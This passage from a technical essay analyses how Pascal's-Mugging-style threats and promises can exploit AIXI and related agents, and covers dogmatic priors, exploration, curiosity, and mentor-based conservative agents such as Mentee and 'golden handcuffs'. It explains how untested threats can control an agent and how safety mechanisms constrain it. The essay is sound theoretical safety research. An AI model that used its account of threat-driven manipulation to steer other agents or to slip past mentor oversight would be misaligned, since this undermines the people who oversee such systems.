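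For classes that are recoverable but may not be value-stable, Ryabko and Hutter prove the weaker result that some policy gets arbitrarily close to the best average reward infinitely often. The policy may do much worse in between. With the patient fraud, its average could alternate forever between nearly 0.5 and below 0.25.

### When recovery depends on the horizon

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also calls some environments recoverable, but defines the word differently. It compares the best discounted value still available after the agent has followed the optimal policy for $t-1$ cycles with the best value available after it has followed any other policy $\pi$ for as long. The environment is recoverable if the largest possible difference vanishes:

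$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbf{E}^{\pi^*}\!\left[V^*_t\right]-\mathbf{E}^{\pi}\!\left[V^*_t\right]\right| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

Here $V^*_t$ is the best value available from cycle $t$ onwards. Whether an environment meets this condition also depends on the discount. Suppose again that the tenth payment works. With a geometric discount, the ten payments the agent still has to make take up the same share of its horizon at every age, so the difference never vanishes. If the horizon keeps growing, their share tends to zero, and so does the difference.

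The thesis proves that in environments that are recoverable in this sense, if an agent is asymptotically optimal, at least on average over its possible histories, its total loss divided by the number of cycles goes to zero. The total counts every loss since the first cycle, relative to an agent that knew the environment. An agent can't achieve this by ruining itself and then acting as well as it still can, because a recoverable environment contains no such ruin.

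The proof needs a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. If the horizon grew in proportion to age, as it does with the discount $1/k^2$, the agent might repeatedly spend a fixed share of the horizon exploring, which would take time proportional to its age. The thesis suggests the discount $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$. Half of the remaining weight lies within the next $1.4\sqrt{t}$ cycles or so, so an agent in its millionth cycle looks only about 1,400 cycles ahead.

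That choice also makes the agent harder to tempt. For a stake of 0.1 and a promised gain of 0.5 per cycle, its threshold in cycle 1,000,000 is a probability of about 0.0001, 500 times the threshold under the quadratic discount. The threshold still falls towards zero as the agent ages, but much more slowly.

The following table shows which muggings fit into each class. The last column uses the thesis's definition of recoverable and the discount it suggests.

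| Mugging | Ergodic (finite) | Value-stable | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stake, any reward comes in the same cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small stake, the $k$-th payment brings a lasting reward | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each payment takes one cycle of work to undo | No | No | No |
| The stake is everything and the mugger is lying | No | No | No |
| One-time offer of a lasting reward from an honest mugger | No | No | No |

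In the last row, an agent that refuses loses the reward for good, even though nobody in that world harms it. The original thought experiments are similar, since the mugger comes once and the consequences are vast. Even when he asks for only five dollars, his story describes a world in which the agent can't recover from refusing.

Ryabko and Hutter also ask what an agent can achieve where some mistakes are permanent. For each environment, they find the best average reward still available after each finite history, and take the lowest of these values. Under conditions similar to value-stability, some policy earns at least this worst-case average in every environment of the class. If a lying mugger leaves his victim able to earn 0.3 per cycle, the guarantee in that world is 0.3. If he takes everything, the guarantee is 0, which any agent achieves.

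### The true world has to be in the class

Even if every environment in a class lets the agent recover easily from mistakes, the theorem applies only if the agent's own environment is in that class. AIXI's class contains only environments that a program can generate.

Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. Ryabko and Hutter consider the class of all infinite sequences, where the agent earns 1 for each symbol it predicts correctly. The agent's actions don't affect the sequence, so no mistake can do lasting harm. But for every policy there is a sequence that makes it wrong in every cycle, so no policy is self-optimizing for this class. Their theorem avoids this by requiring a countable class. AIXI's class is countable because there are countably many programs, so it leaves out nearly all sequences.

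A mugger who could predict AIXI perfectly would generate one of the missing sequences. Suppose that in every cycle he guesses whether AIXI will pay or refuse, and gives a reward of 1 if he is wrong and 0 if he is right. AIXI would then earn 0 in every cycle, while another agent could earn 1 every time by always doing the opposite of what AIXI would do, so AIXI's loss would be the largest possible.

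No program could make the mugger's guesses, at least against a version of AIXI that plans only one cycle ahead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that such an agent succeeds at predicting computable sequences. If a program produced the guesses, the agent would eventually learn to predict them and do the opposite. The perfect mugger is therefore not a computable environment, so no theorem about AIXI's class of environments limits what he can take.

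An ordinary mugger who studies AIXI's past behaviour and usually guesses right may well be a computable environment, which AIXI can learn about like any other. The assumption that the environment is among AIXI's hypotheses fails when the mugger is as powerful as AIXI, because AIXI isn't computable and so isn't among its own hypotheses. AIXI therefore can't fully consider the possibility that the mugger is another AIXI.

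### Muggers as powerful as their victims

Game theorists call a version of this difficulty the grain of truth problem. An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they assign positive probability to the other players' actual policies. The problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses of agents who assume the other players' policies come from that class.

Small examples are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is a policy of the same kind, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. But if they also consider tit for tat, which copies the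 other player's last move, the best response may fall outside the class of policies they consider.

The paper solves the problem for a class that includes all computable policies. It gives every program access to a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even when that program consults the same oracle. A program could use the oracle to find out which of two outputs it is more likely to produce, and then produce the other, contradicting the oracle's answer. The oracle avoids this by answering at random, so that each output has a probability of one half.

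With such an oracle, the Bayes agent for the class is itself a member of the class, so a mugger can be as powerful as his victim and still be one of the environments the victim considers. The mugger also can no longer always guess right. If he and the agent both know the guessing game and each other's policies, optimal play is for both to choose at random, and he guesses right only half the time. The agents in this class are also easier to approximate than AIXI, because a program can produce estimates that converge to correct oracle answers.

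AIXI also assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the buttons. A mugger's threat to destroy or reprogram AIXI can therefore enter its calculation only as a change in what it will perceive, such as a future without reward. AIXI can't consider the possibility that something else will start choosing its actions.

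A simple remedy would be to treat the agent's actions as part of the world and use one universal prior to predict both actions and perceptions. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Its actions still come from a process that no program can reproduce, so the true process is again outside the agent's hypothesis class. To be safe, they assume that the actions could be any sequence, including the worst possible one.

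They find that this agent may fail to learn even the simplest environment, where the reward in each cycle equals the action, 0 or 1. For some sequence of actions, the probability that the agent's prior gives to the correct rewards so far falls towards zero. Under AIXI's usual prior, that probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because the prior takes the actions as given instead of predicting them.

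With a small correction to the prior, which rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes, as long as the interaction never stops. Whether something similar holds for random environments is an open problem. Wyeth and Hutter also don't know whether the agent would ever choose the troublesome actions by itself. The positive result covers only the consequences of actions the agent actually takes, so an agent that never pays the mugger may predict its own perceptions perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if it paid.

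Wyeth and Hutter consider a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to these problems, because its own actions no longer come from outside its class. They say its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* likewise studies agents that predict both their own actions and their perceptions, so that they can reason about other agents that work the same way.

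An agent can fail to be self-optimizing even when its class contains the true environment. The proof at the start of this section applies unchanged to the reflective class, because that class contains every computable environment, including the two in which the mugger asks for everything. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* likewise finds that a Bayes agent in an unknown environment may never learn to act well, even when its prior gives the true environment a positive weight. If one wrong action could eliminate all future reward, the agent avoids the actions it believes to be dangerous and so never finds out whether they are.

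## Can an untested threat control AIXI for good, and do other agents escape it?

A mugger can exploit this fear with a threat. As long as the agent obeys him, it never finds out whether he is bluffing, so it may keep obeying for the rest of its life. Bounded rewards do limit how much he can demand. Agents that explore more than AIXI test the threat by disobeying, and if it is real, they lose everything.

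### A bluff the agent never calls

Suppose a man demands a payment of $d$ in every cycle. An agent that obeys earns $1-d$ per cycle. If it ever disobeys, it earns 0 forever if the threat is real and 1 forever if it is empty. Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to the threat being real. As an average over the discounted future, obeying forever is worth $1-d$ and disobeying now is worth $1-p$, so the agent obeys if

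$$p > d.$$

The discount cancels, as it did when everything was at stake. Obeying for a while and then stopping doesn't help, because the value of that plan lies between the values of always obeying and never obeying.

Both hypotheses predict a reward of $1-d$ after each payment, so obeying never changes $p$, and the agent makes the same choice in every cycle. If $p$ is 0.1 and $d$ is 0.05, a man who is bluffing takes 0.05 per cycle forever, or 50,000 units over a million cycles. The agents in earlier sections that paid for false promises did so less and less often, but here the average loss never falls. This doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem, because no policy is self-optimizing for both worlds, for the same reason as with the one-time offer in the previous section.

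The loss per cycle stays below $p$, which protects the agent well against a truly Pascalian threat. If the agent thinks the threat has a one-in-a-million chance of being real, the man can get at most a millionth of the maximum reward per cycle. He can't get more by describing a worse punishment, because nothing is worse than a reward of 0 forever. The same limit applies to several muggers together. Ignoring all of them is worth at least 1 minus the probability that at least one of their threats is real, so their combined demands can't exceed that probability. Ten muggers whose threats each have a 1 percent chance of being real can take at most 10 percent of the agent's reward between them.

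The man's control depends on the punishment being permanent. Suppose instead that disobeying him leaves the agent without reward for 1,000 cycles, after which it can obey again. With the same $p$ and $d$, the expected loss from testing him is 0.1 × 950 = 95 units. If he is bluffing, which has probability 0.9, the agent gains 0.05 in every remaining cycle, so an agent with more than about 2,100 cycles left will test him.

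The agent's first action also matters. If it fears punishment for obeying as much as for disobeying, the two fears cancel, and it disobeys to save the payment. If nothing bad happens, it has refuted the man's threat. But if someone had made the agent obey at the start, it would have refuted the opposite fear instead and would still fear disobeying.

### Dogmatic priors

So far $p$ has been an arbitrary number. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter prove that, for almost any behaviour we want AIXI to adopt, we can choose a universal machine that makes $p$ close to 1. They call the resulting prior dogmatic.

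Let $\pi$ be any policy that a computer can follow, such as "pay anyone who asks", let $\xi$ be any universal mixture, and let $\varepsilon$ be any small positive number. Then there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ under which AIXI keeps following $\pi$ as long as the expected reward for doing so under $\xi$ is more than $\varepsilon$ per cycle, on a discounted average.

The construction uses an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ until the agent does something $\pi$ would not do. From then on, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

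$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The two weights add up to less than 1, which Hutter's framework allows, and only their ratio matters here. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same things, so no experience can change the ratio, and the share of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Following $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$ by assumption. Departing from it earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore follows $\pi$.

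This is the threat example with $p = 1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent is 99 percent sure that disobedience leads to hell, and it will give up nearly 99 percent of the maximum reward to avoid hell. The result is stronger for an agent with a finite lifetime, because for every policy there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy for its whole life.

The agent still considers every computable environment. The dogmatic machine needs a few more bits to run ordinary programs, at most 7 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. An ordinary machine can also simulate the dogmatic one with a program whose length depends mainly on how complicated $\pi$ is, and "pay anyone who asks" is very simple. Leike and Hutter consider ruling out bad machines by requiring short translations to and from some reference machine, but someone still has to choose the reference machine. They also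 mention that Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but failed because the probability distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

An untested threat can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. AIXI with the dogma for $\pi$ also gets only a third of them right, while random guessing would get half. An agent that cares only about the current cycle is immune, because threats about the future don't affect its choices. The Bayes agent for the class of ergodic Markov decision processes is also immune if its horizon grows without limit, because that class contains no hell.

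A dogmatic prior is only partly a Pascal's Mugging, because the stakes are bounded and the agent gives the feared outcome a weight of 99 percent. Obeying makes sense for an agent that believes this, so the mistake is in the belief. In both cases, though, the agent acts on a claim it has no evidence for, and its caution keeps it from getting any.

The theorem also doesn't show that AIXI would obey on an ordinary machine. If a world that punishes refusal takes 20 more bits to describe than one that doesn't, AIXI gives it about a millionth of the weight, as with the one-in-a-million threat above. Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural machine, so nobody can turn that judgement into a guarantee.

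### What is left of AIXI's optimality?

The same paper shows that one can say little in AIXI's favour without first choosing a universal Turing machine. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

The proof uses "buddy environments" to show that no rival policy beats a given policy $\pi$ across the whole class. Suppose a rival does better than $\pi$ in some environment. At some point the two must act differently after the same history. A program can reproduce that history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it takes the rival's. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in that environment. The program needs to store only a finite history and one action, so the argument works even if no computer could follow $\pi$. Agents that pay every mugger and agents that pay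 none are therefore both Pareto optimal.

AIXI also earns the highest expected reward under its own prior, so *From AGI to ASI* describes it as the upper bound on universal intelligence. This measure scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI is the upper bound by definition if it and the measure use the same universal Turing machine. If they use different machines, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum on some machines.

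Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no optimality property that is both nontrivial and independent of the machine. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, whatever its prior, but this doesn't help the man's victim, which correctly predicts a reward of $1-d$ in every cycle and never learns that it could have received 1.

### Agents that keep exploring

AIXI obeys the man because it doesn't explore enough. Hutter had conjectured that in every computable environment, AIXI would act optimally on average in the long run. Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, then asked whether any agent could do better. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best available value goes to zero. It is weakly asymptotically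 optimal if the average of that gap over time goes to zero, so it can still make infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, for any computable discount. To retell their proof with a mugger, suppose that refusing earns a reward of 0.5 and paying earns 0. If the mugger is a fraud, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of payments. In another world, a long enough run after that point brings a reward of 1 forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run of 29 payments is enough for the proof. The agent never makes such a run, so it can't tell the two worlds apart, and in the second it gets a value of 0.5 when it could have had about 0.75.

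Some policies are weakly optimal under geometric discounting, though none of them is computable, and no policy is weakly optimal under the quadratic discount. In cycle $t$, an agent with the quadratic discount looks about $t$ cycles ahead, so a mugger can ask it to keep paying until cycle $2t$ and still make the offer look worthwhile. An agent that keeps testing such offers spends a fixed share of its life on them. A horizon that grows in proportion to age satisfies Hutter's condition for ergodic processes, but it rules out even weak optimality in the class of environments AIXI faces.

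The weakly optimal agent that Lattimore and Hutter construct acts on the first hypothesis in a list that fits its experience, and occasionally explores with a burst of random actions. A burst begins in cycle $k$ with probability $1/k$, so the agent's first action is always random, and it can expect about 14 bursts in its first million cycles. During a burst, it may pay or defy a mugger whether or not it believes his threat. If there are two actions and the mugger is there from the start, the agent has an even chance of disobeying him at once.

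Kim and Lee's proposed version of Self-AIXI also acts at random, but with a fixed probability. If that probability is one percent and there are two actions, an agent that believes the threat still disobeys in one cycle out of 200 on average. The chance that it obeys for 1,000 cycles in a row is less than one percent.

Randomness also makes strong optimality possible. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which achieves strong optimality in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn, and there is a lot to learn by defying a threat that nobody has tested.

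### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is another way to explore. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. The agent picks one environment at random, with probability equal to its current weight, and for one effective horizon acts as if that environment were real. Then it picks again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best available value goes to zero in any countable class of environments.

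Unlike AIXI, this agent never multiplies the size of a promise by its probability, which is the step that Pascal's Mugging exploits. If the world in which the mugger is honest has a weight of one in a million, the agent acts on his promise about once in a million draws. Once the promise is large enough to make paying the best policy in that world, a larger one doesn't make the agent pay more often. Because the agent doesn't sum over environments, it could still choose an action if rewards were unbounded, as long as the best value in each environment was finite. But its guarantees assume rewards between 0 and 1.

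An agent that ignores the stakes can also lose reward. Leike and colleagues describe an agent with one safe option that earns almost the maximum and $n$ others, one of which earns 1 while the rest earn 0. Suppose 1,000 strangers each offer to raise the agent's reward from 0.999 to 1, and only one is honest. Over 1,000 cycles, a Bayes agent ignores them all and loses a total of 1 unit of reward. Thompson sampling tries about half of them and loses about 500 units.

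Thompson sampling is reckless with threats. If a threat has a 10 percent chance of being real, the agent has a 90 percent chance of drawing the world where the threat is empty and disobeying immediately. Even with a dogmatic prior that puts 99 percent of its weight on hell, the agent has a 63 percent chance of disobeying within 100 draws. If the threat is real, disobeying puts the agent in hell. If the man is bluffing, disobeying is good, which is why *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling as a remedy for bad priors.

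The proof sketch in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* helps explain how the agent learns that an environment is too optimistic or too pessimistic. When the agent draws one that offers more reward than the true environment, it tries the policy that is best there and finds that the reward falls short. When it draws one that offers less, such as the one where the threat is real although the man is in fact bluffing, it obeys and so doesn't test the threat. It discovers the bluff only when it draws a better environment and earns more than the threat allowed.

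A fraud who always has a new excuse can keep collecting from a Thompson sampling agent forever. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two consecutive actions that each sacrifice some reward might unlock a higher reward after any cycle $k$. The agent tries them less and less often but never stops, so Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

### Optimism

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) studies an agent that always acts on the most favourable hypothesis it hasn't yet refuted. When its observations contradict that hypothesis, the agent drops it and switches to the next most favourable one. In a finite class of deterministic environments, this can happen only finitely many times, after which the agent acts optimally in every cycle.

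At the first meeting, the optimist pays a mugger for any promise that would make it better off, however improbable. It ignores every threat, because the world where the threat is empty is the better one. However, it can fall for each false hypothesis only once. With a discount factor of 0.99 and N environments in the class, its value falls short of the best available by more than one percent of the maximum in at most about 460N cycles.

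That protection disappears when the list of hypotheses is infinite. In the earlier example, where the $k$-th payment brings a lasting reward, the most favourable remaining hypothesis is always that the next payment will work, so the optimist would pay a fraud in every cycle. The Bayes agent with the same discount stopped after 17 payments. Sunehag and Hutter prove their results only for finite classes and for infinite classes that are compact, which roughly means that a finite number of environments can approximate all the others.

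### Curiosity and the cat

Every agent discussed so far that reliably defies an empty threat also defies a real one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this is unavoidable for asymptotically optimal agents. They assume that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever. Then, for any event, including the agent's own destruction, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either bring it about or become unable to. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

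The proof relies on the possibility that the next attempt will turn out differently, which is also the mugger's excuse. Suppose the agent has tried something $n-1$ times and then stops for good. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen, but in that world the $n$-th attempt leads to heaven. A strongly optimal agent has to do well in that world too, so it must try again. The same argument applies after every further attempt, so the agent must try infinitely many times. If each attempt carries at least some fixed chance of destruction, the agent can't survive them all.

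If the man's threat in the first example is real, the best a strongly asymptotically optimal agent can earn is $1-d$, so there is no heaven and the theorem applies. The agent will therefore disobey him sooner or later. If he instead keeps offering a false promise, the agent will accept infinitely often.

Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable that AIXI stops exploring. In support, one of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. In their example, one action earns 0.5 and the other may start to earn 1 at some unknown time. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action in the first cycle raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failure in cycle 100, another attempt would lower it to at most 0.46, so the agent never tries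 that action again.

### Asking a mentor

If exploring is dangerous, the agent can leave it to someone who knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human, choose its action. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. If its horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In a simple simulated world with traps, it outperformed both its mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents.

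Mentee can still give in to a threat, and it won't defy one out of curiosity. When it isn't deferring to the mentor, it maximizes expected reward just as AIXI does, so it obeys if $p$ is greater than $d$. It stops obeying only if the mentor, acting in its place, disobeys the man and nothing happens. It will also accept a promise on its own if the expected reward is high enough.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, change how the agent evaluates its options. Their agent ranks its hypotheses by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a share $\beta$ of the total probability, say 95 percent. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case across those hypotheses.

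In the threat example, suppose the chance that the threat is real is 1 percent. The world where the threat is empty then has 99 percent of the probability, so the pessimist considers only that world and ignores the threat. At 10 percent, it also considers the world where the threat is real, and the worst case of disobeying is a reward of 0. The pessimist now obeys as long as obeying leaves it any reward, while AIXI would give up at most 10 percent of its reward. The pessimist is much harder to tempt with a promise. It pays the mugger only if paying looks better in the worst case, so with just two possible worlds it must be more than 95 percent sure that the mugger is honest.

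The paper's main safety result needs $\beta$ to be very close to 1. For any event that is not too hard to recognize, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause it unless the mentor already has. The proof considers a world identical to the real one except that reward drops to 0 forever once the event happens. Until the event happens, experience can't refute this world, and an agent that keeps it in mind will not cause the event. The dogmatic prior uses the same kind of imaginary threat, but here the threat keeps the agent within the precedent the mentor has set.

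The first time a stranger makes a demand, the agent has no precedent for paying or refusing. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would then assign both a worst case of 0, and its rules would make it defer to the mentor. If the mentor refuses and no disaster follows, the agent can refuse the next mugger by itself but still won't consider paying. If the mentor pays and no disaster follows, the agent can pay the next mugger by itself but still won't consider refusing, so it may obey muggers for good.

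Such caution requires a $\beta$ extremely close to 1. Suppose the imaginary world takes 20 more bits to describe than the real one, and the real one has a weight of 0.1 after a period of training. To keep the chance of failure below one percent, $\beta$ must be within about one billionth of 1. The agent must then take very many improbable disasters seriously, and it is guaranteed only to eventually do at least as well as its mentor.

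*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) makes some of these guarantees more precise. It studies Markov decision processes that may have infinitely many states and in which some mistakes are permanent. The agent asks a mentor for help and applies what it learns to similar situations. Its total regret and the number of times it asks both grow more slowly than the length of its life, so its average regret and the share of cycles in which it asks go to zero. One refusal by the mentor could teach such an agent how to treat every similar mugger, though a mugger with a truly new story would more likely prompt another question.

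*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies a Bayesian agent in general environments that believes rewards can be as low as $-L$, a large negative number, although actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent avoids any new scheme that could plausibly lead to $-L$. If its predicted value falls below a fixed threshold, a mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor grows more slowly than its lifetime, and that its own optimizing never triggers a simple, checkable condition that no mentor has triggered before. If paying a mugger counts as such a condition, the agent won't choose to pay unless a mentor has already done so.

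This agent uses Pascalian reasoning as a safety device, since a small probability of an enormous loss is what keeps it away from untested ideas. Suppose $L$ is 1,000 and the agent earns 0.5 per cycle. It will reject even a promise of 1 per cycle forever if it sees more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance that accepting leads to $-L$ forever. But the same imagined loss makes threats more effective once obeying has become the familiar choice. If disobeying might bring $-L$ forever, the agent obeys when

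$$p > \frac{d}{1+L}.$$

For a demand of 0.05, this agent would pay if the threat had a probability of about 1 in 20,000, whereas AIXI with ordinary rewards would need 1 in 20. A man whose demands a mentor once accepted could therefore control this agent with a much less believable threat, unless the predicted value falls far enough for the mentor to step in.
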